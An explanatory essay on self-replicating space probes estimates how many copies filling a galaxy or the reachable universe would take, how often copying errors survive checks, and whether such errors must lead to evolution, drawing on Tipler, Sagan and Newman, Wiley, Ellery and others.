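# How many copies self-replicating space probes would make, and whether any copying error rate above zero leads to evolution

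## Self-copying probes and the claim that errors must lead to evolution

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that carries the equipment and instructions to build copies of itself from local material. Nobody has built one. The idea interests astronomers because a single launch could put a probe at every star in the galaxy over millions of years, as each new probe sends out others. A standard objection is that no copying process is perfect and settling a galaxy takes a great many copies, so mutant probes must eventually appear and begin to evolve as living things do.

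The physicist J. D. Bernal proposed a self-reproducing spacecraft in 1929, according to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines. Such craft are usually called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in the 1940s that a machine could in theory make any device, including itself, given materials and a construction program. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, stresses that von Neumann separated the description of the machine from the machinery that carries it out. In a probe, that description is the blueprint, a set of stored digital instructions. A parent probe follows the blueprint to build a new body and copies the blueprint into the new body's memory. The worry about evolution centres on the blueprint because a copying error can reach every descendant of the probe that receives it, whereas a building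 error usually harms only one probe.

### How a wave of probes would fill a galaxy

The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler gave the scheme its best-known form in a 1980 paper, published in Catalan as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), or "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist". Tipler's payload is a self-reproducing machine of roughly human intelligence. One engine slows it at the target star, and another, perhaps an electric drive or a solar sail, moves it around there. The probe looks for asteroids and comets, which star and planet formation leaves behind almost everywhere, and mines them for metals and hydrocarbons. It uses these to build copies of itself and of the rocket that brought it, launches the copies at the nearest stars, and stays behind to explore. Each copy does the same on arrival.

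Robert Freitas, an early designer of replicating machines, worked out the hardware in more detail in the same year. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) describes his design as a probe that would deliver a 450-tonne robotic factory, which would grow to full capacity after landing. The factory would have excavators, chemical processors, a fabrication laboratory and assembly robots. The equipment list also included repair machines and "verification testers", so Freitas was thinking about inspection from the start.

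The speed of the wave depends on how long a probe takes to fly between neighbouring stars and how long it takes to build its successors. Tipler assumed that stars are 5 light years apart, ships travel at one twentieth of the speed of light, and construction takes a century. Each flight then also takes a century, so the frontier advances 5 light years every 200 years and crosses a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in 4 million years. Tipler also calculated the crossing time for the rockets of 1980, which could reach about 0.0003 of the speed of light with help from Jupiter's gravity. Each flight would take nearly 17,000 years, so the century of construction would hardly matter, and the crossing would take about 300 million years.

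Even the slower figure is a few per cent of the galaxy's age. The times are this short because the probes work in parallel, so the total depends on how far the frontier has to travel, not on how many stars lie behind it. Gregory Matloff's later estimate, summarised on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, falls between Tipler's two. Matloff relied on close encounters between stars and assumed that the number of occupied systems doubles every 500,000 years. He estimated that the wave would pass through most of the galaxy in about 18 million years.

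### The dispute over whether anyone would build them

Tipler argued that if a technological civilization had arisen in the galaxy well before ours, its probes would have had time to reach the Solar System. None are here, so he concluded that no such civilization exists. This sharpened a case that the astrophysicist Michael Hart had made in 1975. Many scientists disliked the conclusion, and one way to resist it was to deny that anyone sensible would launch such machines.

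Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, made this argument in a letter of May 1981, one of several that Physics Today later printed under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982). The machines "will mutate, just as life does", Benford wrote, because no template can guarantee a faithful copy and cosmic rays would keep altering the instructions. A changed probe might compete with its makers for raw materials, or return home deranged and attack them. Benford saw that Tipler's argument depended on unlimited doubling, which would also make a bad probe dangerous. He thought a prudent society would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light years). In the same batch of letters, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued from thermodynamics that a copying system that never makes errors would need infinite energy. "Sooner or later", they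 wrote, some machines would stop recognising their own kind and would strip one another for raw material.

The famous version of this objection comes from Carl Sagan and William Newman's 1983 paper, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. According to Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, they argued that a wise and cautious civilization would never develop self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead the probes to wipe out the home world or to exceed any reasonable limit on their own reproduction. In the latter case, they argued, the probes would spread like a cancer until they had turned all the matter in the galaxy into more probes.

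The reply was in print before the objection. As Wiley points out, Tipler had dealt with mutation in the very paper that Sagan and Newman were attacking. Tipler conceded that copying might be imperfect, that some copy might lose the program that keeps it under control, and that this copy would then go its own way. He offered the makers three ways to live with the risk:

- They could weave the control program so tightly into the rest of the instructions that a copy which lost it would fail to form at all. Tipler compared this with the restrictions that genetic engineers impose on the cells they work with.
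- They could program the probes to found colonies of the makers' own species, and the colonists could destroy any probe that ran wild.
- They could decide not to mind, since a runaway probe would be an intelligent being made of metal and would have a right to its freedom.

Some of these answers are much stronger than others. Tying the control program to everything else is ordinary engineering, and Wiley thinks a simple checksum might be enough to do it. A checksum is a number calculated from a file that almost always changes if the file does, so a builder that finds a mismatch can stop work. The colonies look like a weaker defence, because they would have to survive and stay watchful at one star after another. Appealing to machine rights means accepting that the probes may change and denying only that this would be a disaster. Tipler still defended this position in a December 1986 letter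 to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that Sagan expected advanced civilizations to stop intelligent machines from spreading, and replied that such machines would be persons, whose reproduction nobody may restrict.

Wiley attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about the probes. Sagan and Newman seem to imagine makers slightly ahead of us who recklessly add replication to an ordinary spacecraft. Tipler's side imagines far older civilizations, whose probes are at least as intelligent as a person and would notice if one of their offspring were badly abnormal. This explanation has some merit, but it settles less than Wiley suggests. More intelligent probes would miss fewer errors when inspecting their offspring, but they would still miss some, which would not satisfy someone who believes that any error rate above zero is fatal.

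Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand made a different argument about mutation in 2005. As Wiley describes it, a civilization might well launch the probes, but some mutants would prey on the rest, and a whole food web might develop in one corner of the galaxy while the exploration stalled. This would require much more evolution than the cancer Sagan and Newman feared, which needs just one lineage that keeps copying itself without restraint. A food web requires many changes, each building on earlier ones.

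Ellery thinks neither side clearly won the original debate, though he finds Sagan's side weak. Wiley complains that later modellers left self-replicating probes out of their simulations of galactic exploration because of this one exchange. The belief that mutation is inevitable persists. In April 2026 a reader of Centauri Dreams commented that however carefully designers program such probes, "eventually they will morph" into something quite unlike what anyone intended.

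### Three claims inside one

In its strong form the belief comes to this: any error rate above zero, multiplied by enough copies, guarantees evolution. Its appeal is easy to see. Nobody can promise an error rate of exactly zero, and a small number multiplied by a large enough one is large. But the multiplication yields a large number of errors, and errors are some way short of evolution. The sentence runs together three claims:

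1. Some copying error occurs and gets past every check.
2. Some such error yields a viable variant, meaning a changed probe that can still replicate and that passes its change on.
3. Some viable variant begins sustained evolution, meaning repeated rounds of new variation and selection that build up change.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. Suppose one digit changes in the part of the blueprint that specifies a bearing in the mining drill, and every check misses it. The new probe's drill seizes after an hour, so the probe never builds anything and its lineage ends. Suppose instead that the change makes the bearing slightly heavier. The probe is then a viable variant, and its copies inherit the heavier bearing, but it replicates no faster than other probes and evolution need not follow.

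Now suppose that the change deletes the instruction to stop after a set number of copies. This variant, which Sagan and Newman feared, does multiply faster than the others and could ruin a galaxy. But if it copies itself as accurately as its ancestors did, its descendants may all be identical, and only a single harmful mutation will have spread. Someone worried about safety may care more about this case than about evolution proper, which is a good reason to distinguish the two.

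Biologists' standard account is that evolution by natural selection needs variation, heredity and differential reproduction. Individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents in the ways that differ, and some of the inherited differences must affect how many surviving offspring an individual leaves. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) apply the biologist John Maynard Smith's version of this account to machines. Replicators are "units of evolution" if they multiply, like produces like, and inheritance is inexact. If they also have hereditary differences in fecundity or survival, natural selection follows. Natural selection cannot occur without inexact inheritance, however fast the machines multiply.

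Self-replicating probes multiply by design, and they inherit their blueprint. Evolution also requires variation, which their makers would try to prevent. For replicating machines in general, Freitas and Merkle recommend strict copying fidelity and a system that produces the same design in every generation. A defender of the strong claim can rightly reply that fidelity is never perfect, but a rare error adds only a little variation, and it leads to differential reproduction only if the changed probe leaves more or fewer working copies than the others.

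### Putting the claim into numbers

Three quantities are enough to make the first two claims precise. A replication event is the making of one complete new replicator, including its copy of the blueprint. N is the number of replication events across all lineages in the expansion. Wiley sets N roughly equal to the number of stars in the galaxy.

The residual error rate, μ (mu), is the chance per replication that a heritable change survives every check. It includes damage to the stored blueprint since the last copy, because a probe may carry its instructions through thousands of years of cosmic rays before using them. μ is very different from the raw error rate, which is how often bits or parts go wrong before any checking or correction. A memory may suffer faults every day and still have a tiny μ if the machinery around it finds and repairs nearly all of them.

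The viable fraction, v, is the share of surviving errors that yield a viable variant. The seized drill counts towards μ but not towards v, because the resulting probe is not viable.

When one error is enough to produce a viable variant, the expected number of viable variants in the whole expansion, λ (lambda), is the product of the three:

λ = N × μ × v

A small expansion might involve a million replication events. If one surviving error arises per ten thousand copies (μ = 0.0001), the expansion produces 100 surviving errors on average. If one in a hundred of those errors yields a probe that can still replicate and pass on the change (v = 0.01), the expected number of viable variants is λ = 1. Because λ is an average, any particular expansion of this size might produce no viable variant, or two, or five.

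Tipler's safeguards and Wiley's checksum affect different parts of this calculation. A checksum that halts construction lowers μ by stopping errors from surviving. A control program that a copy cannot lose without failing altogether lowers v for the most dangerous kind of change, because a copy that would have escaped control does not function at all. Colonists who destroy stray probes affect neither number, since they act only after a variant exists.

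The strong claim relies on the fact that, in the formula, λ grows without limit as N does for any fixed μ and v above zero. If v is exactly zero, λ stays at zero however many copies are made. An engineer, however, starts with an expansion of a more or less given size and needs to know whether μ and v can be made small enough for it. In the example, a thousandfold reduction in μ lowers λ from 1 to 0.001, and the expansion would have to be a thousand times larger to bring λ back to 1. To guarantee evolution in an expansion of a definite size, the strong claim would have to show that no achievable error rate is low enough for that number of copies. This does not follow from the fact that any given error rate would be too high for some larger number of copies.

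Sustained evolution depends on whether any variant leaves more descendants than the original design, and whether those descendants keep varying. The product λ measures neither, so even a thousand variants (λ = 1,000) would not establish that sustained evolution occurs.

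## How many copies a galaxy or the reachable universe would take

N is the easiest of the three factors in λ to estimate, because it depends mostly on the number of stars and on how much the makers want done at each one. It could still be anything from about 10¹¹ (100 billion) to about 10⁶¹. Most of that range comes from the choice of what to count as a copy.

### One probe for every star

Surveying the whole galaxy takes at least one probe per star. Wiley assumes the galaxy has about 100 billion stars, give or take a factor of ten, which gives N ≈ 10¹¹. Other figures fall within that range. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a study of how one civilization could settle every galaxy within reach, use 250 billion stars. Matloff's doubling estimate, as Centauri Dreams reports it, ends with probes in 68.7 billion systems.

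Each star takes one new probe, whether the parent stays put or travels on. Tipler's parent probe stays where it is and sends its copies on. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated a probe that gathers matter from interstellar space as it flies, builds one copy on the way and releases it at the next star. Parent and copy then leave for different unvisited stars.

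A real expansion would waste some copies. Nicholson and Forgan gave every simulated probe instant knowledge of where all the others were heading, which they admit is unrealistic. If news travels no faster than light, two probes will sometimes pick the same star. Other probes will never arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that, because of dust, the makers of unshielded probes should launch 40 towards each galaxy if the probes travel between galaxies at 99 per cent of light speed, though two are enough at 80 per cent or less. A probe destroyed by dust leaves no descendants, but it still counts towards N because building it was a replication event. If only one in 40 probes survived the trip between stars, N would rise to 4 × 10¹².

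Wiley also estimates that between 100 and 10¹¹ probes, from all the civilizations in the galaxy's history, should have reached our solar system. Wiley calls this figure absurd and offers it as a measure of how puzzling the probes' absence is. If every star had received as many, the galaxy would have seen between 10¹³ and 10²² replication events. These events should not be counted in a single N, however, because different civilizations would build different designs, each with its own μ and v.

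### Every galaxy within reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a probe that leaves today can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts that limit at 16.6 billion light years, in present-day distance, for a probe travelling at the speed of light. Slower probes have a shorter reach, which Armstrong and Sandberg calculated for three speeds. The last column below multiplies their galaxy counts by Wiley's 10¹¹ stars per galaxy.

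| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Farthest reach (billion light years) | Galaxies reached | Stars reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.16 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 80% | 7.6 | 7.62 × 10⁸ | 7.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ |

One probe per star therefore makes N roughly 10²⁰. The galaxy counts come from the average density of galaxies, which is 170 billion in an observable volume of 1.3 × 10³¹ cubic parsecs. Recalculating with those two figures gives counts about a tenth lower than the printed ones, a difference too small to matter here.

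A larger uncertainty is that the count of 170 billion includes only bright galaxies. Gott and colleagues, who gave that count in *A Map of the Universe* (2005), also estimated the density of stars directly and concluded that a radio signal sent now will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. No probe can outrun the signal, so this is also an upper limit for probes. The possible range is then 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²¹, with 10²⁰ near the middle on a logarithmic scale.

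These figures assume that each probe flies straight to its target galaxy. In *A causal limit to communication*, any delay reduces how far a probe can reach, because the target galaxies keep receding while it stops to build. An expansion that pauses at one galaxy after another will reach fewer galaxies.

Several civilizations together could reach more of the universe than any one of them. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a model by the astronomer David Kipping in which waves of probes start in scattered galaxies and spread at a tenth of light speed. If only one galaxy in 240,000 had started such a wave, the waves would have filled half the universe by now. Together, the civilizations' probes could visit all of the roughly 6 × 10²² stars in the observable universe. Kipping left out mutation to keep the model simple.

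### Replacing probes that wear out

The count so far covers only one probe per star. Makers who want a lasting presence must also replace probes as they fail. If each of the galaxy's 10¹¹ sites gets a new probe every million years for 10 billion years, about the present age of the galaxy, each site needs 10,000 replacements. The whole galaxy then needs 10¹⁵, which is 10,000 times the number of copies that first filled it.

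The million-year interval is a guess, and N is inversely proportional to it. Nicholson and Forgan mention an earlier simulation, by Carlos Cotta and Álvaro Morales, that gave probes a working life of 50 million years. With that lifetime, each site needs 200 replacements, and N falls to 2 × 10¹³. If probes lasted only 1,000 years, N would be 10¹⁸. Replacing probes every million years at 10²⁰ stars, over the same period, would take 10²⁴ copies.

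Good self-repair would lengthen a probe's life and so reduce N. But a probe that lasts 50 million years has to preserve its blueprint for that long before making the next copy, and damage to the stored blueprint counts towards μ.

### When the unit is smaller than a spacecraft

All these totals count whole probes. A probe might instead arrive as a small seed and multiply at its destination, in which case the number of copies depends on how much each replicator weighs. Armstrong and Sandberg use "replicator" for the self-copying payload and "probe" for the payload together with its rocket. They consider three sizes:

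- 500 tonnes is their upper limit, and comes from Freitas's 1980 design.
- 30 grams is the size they adopt for most of their calculations. They argue from nature that it is reasonable, since an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still build a tree that makes more acorns.
- 3.91 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms is their lower limit. It is the mass of a molecular assembler that Merkle and Freitas designed on paper, which would weigh less than a hundredth as much as an *E. coli* bacterium.

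Armstrong and Sandberg also describe how a civilization could take Mercury apart for raw material. This would take 31 years, with solar collectors made from the planet powering the removal of the rest. Mercury's mass, 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, is therefore a fair guess at how much material replicators might use in one planetary system if they took planets apart. It would make 7 × 10¹⁷ replicators of 500 tonnes, 10²⁵ of 30 grams, or 8 × 10⁴⁰ of the smallest kind. If every system supplied the same mass, the smallest kind would number about 10⁵² across the galaxy's 10¹¹ systems and over 10⁶¹ across the systems reachable at 99 per cent of light speed.

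Unless replicators reuse one another's material, N cannot exceed the available mass divided by the mass of one replicator. That limit is higher if they use more than one planet. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) cites a total of about 10⁴⁷ probes after 150 generations for Sagan and Newman's scenario, in which runaway replication consumes the galaxy. A hundred billion stars like the Sun have a total mass of about 2 × 10⁴¹ kilograms, which is enough for 10⁴⁷ probes only if each weighs about 2 milligrams. If each probe weighed 500 tonnes, the same stars would yield 4 × 10³⁵.

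If new replicators can reuse the material of old ones, the supply of material no longer limits N, which depends instead on how long the process runs and how much energy it has. Freitas's 500-tonne design needed 500 years to replicate, mostly because its fuel accumulates slowly. If machines with the total mass of Mercury were rebuilt every 500 years for 10 billion years, they would go through 20 million rounds, and the total for a single system would rise from 7 × 10¹⁷ to about 10²⁵.

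The figures for the smallest replicator need the most caution. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle describe it as a device that floats in liquid octane and builds rigid hydrocarbon objects from dissolved acetylene. Mercury is about 70 per cent metal and 30 per cent silicate rock, so most of it is the wrong material. The assembler also stores no blueprint and receives each instruction as a pressure pulse from an external sound generator. Making another assembler therefore doesn't count as a replication event for λ, because the new assembler has no instructions of its own to pass on. If one controlling machine held the blueprint and directed a trillion assemblers, N would count only the controlling machine. The figure of 10⁴¹ per system is an upper limit set by the available matter, and a realistic N would be far lower.

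Makers who only want to explore have no reason to turn planets into replicators. For the probes in Tipler's scheme, the relevant range is 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ copies per galaxy. Anyone who argues from much larger numbers is assuming that the makers want to build something, or that runaway copying has already started.

### The comparison with cell division

Wiley uses N to argue that the danger of a runaway is small. A human body goes through roughly 10,000 trillion (10¹⁶) cell divisions in a lifetime, which is 100,000 times the number of replication events in a survey of the galaxy with one probe per star. Any division might start a cancer, but many people never have one. Wiley infers that even if the makers' engineering were no better than blind evolution, the risk of a "cancer" among the probes would be about one hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

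Human cancer provides a baseline for the risk of runaway replication. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, says that cancer causes around 30 per cent of deaths in developed countries. Spread over the 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a human lifetime, that is one fatal cancer per 3 × 10¹⁶ divisions. At the same rate, 10¹¹ replications would carry a risk of about 3 in a million. Replacing probes for 10 billion years (N = 10¹⁵) would raise the risk to 3 per cent, and expanding through the reachable universe (N = 10²⁰) would be expected to produce about 3,000 runaways. Wiley's reassurance therefore applies only to a single survey of a single galaxy.

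The inference also assumes that risk rises in proportion to the number of copies. *Levy model of cancer* (2015) makes the same assumption about human tissues. It estimates a tissue's cancer risk by multiplying the number of stem cells by the number of replication steps each goes through, and checks the result against lifetime risks in different tissues. The proportion does not hold between species. Ellery notes that larger, longer-lived individuals get more cancer than others of their own species, but that larger, longer-lived species do not get more than smaller ones. This pattern, called Peto's paradox, implies that the risk per division varies with an animal's defences, so we cannot simply apply a human rate to a machine whose defences nobody has measured.

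Nicholson and Forgan reject the comparison for another reason. They say a probe would probably have many components that each correspond to a cell, as well as complex firmware and software. If each probe had 100,000 such components, making the galaxy's probes would involve as many component copies as there are cell copies in a human body, which would eliminate Wiley's margin.

A component should be counted like a cell only if it stores instructions and copies them. Freitas's 1980 design had 86 distinct device structures, according to Freitas and Merkle, and counting one of each would leave most of the margin intact. A 500-tonne factory would probably have more than 100,000 individual parts, but a faulty motor doesn't copy itself the way a cell copies its genome for its daughters.

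The point about software is more serious. A dividing human cell copies about 6 billion letters of DNA, or 1.5 gigabytes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that describing the connections of a human brain takes about 100 terabytes. If a probe with the human-level intelligence that Tipler wanted needed a program of that size, each replication would copy nearly 70,000 times as much information as a cell division. Wiley's factor of 100,000 would shrink to about 1.5 if it were measured in bits copied.

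A simpler probe would restore the margin. Ellery proposes storing the blueprint in core rope memory, an old technology that resists radiation and records each bit by threading a wire through or around a magnetic ring. It holds about 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, so 1.5 gigabytes would fill 4,800 cubic metres. A blueprint stored this way would have to be much smaller than a human genome, so Wiley's comparison would overstate the risk. Nicholson and Forgan agree with Wiley that the danger of mutation would not stop every civilization from building probes.

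Probes that hop from star to star would also form much longer lines of descent than cells do. Human cells in culture stop dividing after about 50 rounds, Ellery says, and a cancer usually needs several mutations to build up in one line of cells.

### Total copies and the length of a line

The depth of a line, d, is the number of successive replications that separate a probe from the first one. N is the number of opportunities for an error across the whole expansion. Depth limits how many errors can accumulate in one probe's ancestry, which matters for outcomes that need many changes, such as Chyba and Hand's food web.

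N can be large while d stays small. If every probe builds one copy per round, the population doubles each round and passes 10¹¹ after 37 rounds. The longest line of descent is then 37 copies deep, but the average probe is only 18.5 copies from the first, because older probes keep building alongside newer ones.

The distances between stars prevent this. With Tipler's hops of 5 light years, a line of 37 copies ends at most 185 light years from home. If stars are about 5 light years apart, a sphere of that radius contains roughly 200,000 of them, far fewer than 100 billion. When probes always move to a neighbouring star, the stars around them are soon taken, and only probes at the frontier can reach new ones. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in such hops takes a line of 20,000 copies, though N is still about 10¹¹.

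Replacing worn-out probes can lengthen the lines of descent further. If the probe at each site is replaced every million years, and each replacement takes its blueprint from the old probe, every line gains 10,000 generations over 10 billion years.

### How designers can change N and d

The simplest way to keep lines short is to build every probe at home and launch each one directly at its star, which makes the depth 1. There is enough material for this, since 10¹¹ replicators of 500 tonnes would weigh 5 × 10¹⁶ kilograms without their rockets, less than a six-millionth of Mercury's mass. Even the longest direct flights would take less time than spreading from star to star. At one twentieth of light speed, a probe crosses 100,000 light years in 2 million years, half the time Tipler's wave takes.

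The drawback is that the blueprint may have to survive those 2 million years without being renewed, instead of the century a short hop takes. The makers would also give up the economic advantage of self-replication, which Wiley describes as the mission supplying its own energy and materials after the first few probes.

Between these extremes, designers can choose how many copies each probe makes. If every probe makes k copies, the depth d needed for N copies is about log N / log k. For 10¹¹ copies, d is about 11 when k is 10, and 2 when k is about 316,000.

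Armstrong and Sandberg favour very large launches of this kind. In the fastest option, a single solar system would send about 165 billion probes, including spares, to other galaxies. With 30-gram replicators, launching the fleet would use at most six hours of the Sun's output for any of the rocket types they consider. Each replicator that arrived would build its own launch system and send probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations would reach nearly every star. They point out that the settlements' behaviour would have far less room to drift over so few generations than over a long series of short hops.

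N would still be around 10²⁰. The two or three generations count only journeys and leave out any copying after arrival. An arriving replicator that weighs 30 grams must first build an industry large enough to dismantle a planet. If it did this by copying itself, it would take 83 doublings to reach Mercury's mass, and a probe launched from that system could come after dozens of generations of copying. To keep d at 2 or 3, the replicator would have to do the work with machines that cannot copy themselves.

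Makers can also arrange for the blueprint to be copied fewer times than the hardware. In what Freitas and Merkle call a broadcast architecture, a machine stores no description of itself and builds copies by following instructions that an outside source sends one at a time. Probes could receive their blueprint from home in the same way, so even the last probe in a line of 20,000 copies would have a blueprint copied directly from the master. Makers could instead give each site a sealed master blueprint for its replacements, so that errors do not pass from one replacement to the next.

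A signal from home may take up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and the receiver must check it for errors too. If probes relay the signal by copying it and sending it on, it again passes through a long line of copies. A signal that leaves home later can't reach as far, so galaxies near the edge of the reachable region will eventually be unable to receive anything more from home.

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery proposes limiting the number of generations by imitating telomeres, the repeated stretches of DNA at the ends of chromosomes, which shorten at each division until the cell stops dividing. *Cellular replication limits in the Luria-Delbrück mutation model* (2015) explains that such a limit protects against cancer because it restricts how many descendants a cell can have and how many divisions can introduce mutations.

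Each probe would have a row of blank memory cells leading into its blueprint memory. Before each round of copying, the parent would physically remove one blank cell from its row, then build offspring with rows of the same reduced length. Copying would stop when no blank cells remained. Ellery prefers this to changing a number in software because it is more robust.

With two offspring per probe in each round, Ellery calculates that 24 rounds are enough for a galaxy. The population triples each time, so the formula gives 3²⁴, or 282 billion machines. (Ellery's own figure of 424 billion is what results from adding up the populations of all the rounds.)

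If probes hop to neighbouring stars, a limit of 24 rounds would end their spread 120 light years from home. Raising the limit to 20,000 would let them cross the galaxy but would barely restrain runaway copying. A population that doubled 20,000 times would exceed 10⁶⁰⁰⁰, so it would run out of matter long before it reached the limit. The counter limits N only if the makers also plan for long flights or large launches.

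To give two offspring identical rows, the parent also needs a device, such as a toggle switch, to count the offspring in each round. Ellery warns that replication could run out of control if this device malfunctions. Cancer is a precedent, since between 85 and 90 per cent of human tumours show activity of telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and most of the others keep their telomeres long by another route. As a last defence, Ellery suggests storing a computer virus in each probe that activates when the probe begins a third offspring in one round. The virus would retrain the probe's neural networks to output their own settings, which would make them useless for anything else.

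The table gives rounded values of N for the main cases, with the depth of the longest line. The last four rows cover only copying within one system and assume that replicators multiply by doubling and never reuse old material.

| Expansion | N | Depth of the longest line |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy, one probe per star, all launched from home | 10¹¹ | 1 |
| Galaxy, one probe per star, unhindered doubling | 10¹¹ | 37 |
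| Galaxy, one probe per star, hops of 5 light years | 10¹¹ | 20,000 |
| The same hops, then replacement every million years for 10 billion years | 10¹⁵ | 30,000, if each replacement copies the last |
| Reachable universe, one probe per star, very large launches | 10²⁰ | 2 or 3, counting journeys only |
| Galaxy, a Mercury's mass per system in 500-tonne replicators | 7 × 10²⁸ | about 60 |
| Galaxy, the same mass in 30-gram replicators | 10³⁶ | about 83 |
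| Galaxy, the same mass in the smallest assemblers | 10⁵² | about 136 |
| Reachable universe, the same mass in the smallest assemblers | 10⁶¹ | about 136 |

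## How often an error survives the checks

Engineers can bring μ, the residual error rate, far below the raw bit error rate in two ways. They can correct errors by using redundant information to restore the right value, or they can just detect them, which is enough if the builder then stops or fetches another copy.

### From one bit to a whole blueprint

Suppose a blueprint has L bits, and each bit has a chance p of going wrong between one replication and the next, either in storage or during copying. If errors strike the bits independently, all L of them stay correct with chance (1 − p)ᴸ. The chance of at least one raw error is therefore

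1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

The average number of wrong bits is L × p. When L × p is far below 1, the chance of an error is close to L × p. When it is large, an error is almost certain.

A blueprint as long as the human genome would take up 1.5 gigabytes, or 1.2 × 10¹⁰ bits. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a paper on safeguards for a self-replicating machine on the Moon, put the typical error rate in spacecraft communications at 10⁻⁶ per bit. They add that space systems routinely achieve 10⁻⁹ and that 10⁻¹⁵ would be desirable. At 10⁻⁶, each copy of the blueprint would have 12,000 wrong bits on average, and at 10⁻⁹ it would have 12. At 10⁻¹⁵, nearly all copies would be free of errors, with about one in 83,000 containing one.

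Ellery and Eiben multiply 10⁻¹⁵ by a maximum population of a million machines and get 10⁻⁹ per machine. That calculation leaves out the length of the blueprint. Each machine copies 1.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, so a million machines would pick up about 12 errors in total.

### Outvoting a bad copy

The simplest way to correct errors is to store several copies of the blueprint and take a majority vote on each bit. With three copies, the vote is wrong only if at least two copies of the bit have flipped. If each copy flips independently with probability p, both copies in a given pair flip with probability p². There are three pairs, so the probability of a wrong result is about 3p².

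For any odd number of copies r, the vote fails when (r+1)/2 or more of them are wrong. If p is small, nearly all failures involve exactly (r+1)/2 wrong copies, because each further wrong copy costs another factor of p. So

chance of a wrong vote ≈ C × p^((r+1)/2)

where C is the number of ways to choose (r+1)/2 copies out of r. It is 3 for three copies, 10 for five and 35 for seven. If p is 10⁻⁶, three copies bring the failure rate to 3 × 10⁻¹² per bit, five to 10⁻¹⁷ and seven to 3.5 × 10⁻²³. Memory grows by the same amount each time, while the failure rate drops by a factor of several hundred thousand.

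The vote has to be on individual bits rather than whole files. If p is 10⁻⁹, each copy of the genome-sized blueprint has about 12 errors, so three whole files would almost certainly all differ, leaving no majority. But two copies would almost never have an error in the same bit, so voting bit by bit leaves a chance of only 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ that anything in the combined blueprint is wrong.

Living things use repetition too. Ellery and Eiben point to *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that survives extreme radiation partly because it carries four to ten copies of its genome. They suggest five copies of each gene for their own machine, modeled on the Space Shuttle's five computers.

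### A petabyte for a billion years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) considered whether advanced AI would let an institution keep its goals for millions of years or longer. Part of their case is that error correction could preserve digital information for that long. On 4 November 2022, a commenter called "trammell" questioned this in the paper's comment thread, writing that for any fixed amount of redundancy, the data will probably not survive a long enough period. This is the same argument as the strong claim about probes, applied to time instead of the number of copies. Trammell then asked how much longer a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would have to be to keep the risk of any error over a billion years below 1 per cent.

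Lukas Finnveden, the lead author, replied on 5 December. He took his raw error rate from a post on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, which gave 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ errors per byte of working memory per month. Dividing by 8 bits and 30 days gives 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. In his scheme, the computer compares all the copies of each bit once a day and resets them to the majority value, which amounts to 3.65 × 10¹¹ checks in a billion years.

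- **One copy.** Each bit flips 5.5 times on average, so the chance that it never flips is e⁻⁵·⁵, or about 0.4 per cent. A bit that flips twice returns to its old value, however, so after a billion years an unprotected bit is right about half the time. It holds no more information than a coin toss.
- **Three copies.** The daily chance of a wrong vote is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or 6.75 × 10⁻²². Over a billion years this comes to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit, and over the whole petabyte to about 2 million wrong bits. Finnveden's reply gives a rounder "million".
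- **Five copies.** The daily chance falls to 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or 3.4 × 10⁻³². Over a billion years and 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, the expected number of wrong bits is 0.0001, so the petabyte survives intact with a probability of 99.99 per cent.

Five petabytes are therefore enough, since they keep the risk a hundred times lower than the 1 per cent that trammell asked for. Two more copies would cut the risk to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

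With five copies, the risk rises with the cube of the raw error rate. If that rate were ten times higher than Finnveden assumed, the risk would be nearly 10 per cent. The risk also rises with the square of the time between votes, because more copies can go wrong before the next vote corrects them. Voting once a year instead of once a day would leave about 13 wrong bits.

Finnveden also allowed for accidents that destroy all the data at one site. He imagined five sites, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster on any day, and staff who replace a lost copy within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 10⁻¹⁵, which adds up to 0.04 per cent over a billion years. With five copies at each of the five sites, storing one petabyte of data takes 25 petabytes of space.

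Trammell wondered whether a civilization that spent 24/25 of its storage on redundancy would lose out to its competitors. Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files would need so much protection. A probe's blueprint is one of them, but 25 copies of a 1.5-gigabyte blueprint would fit on a cheap memory card.

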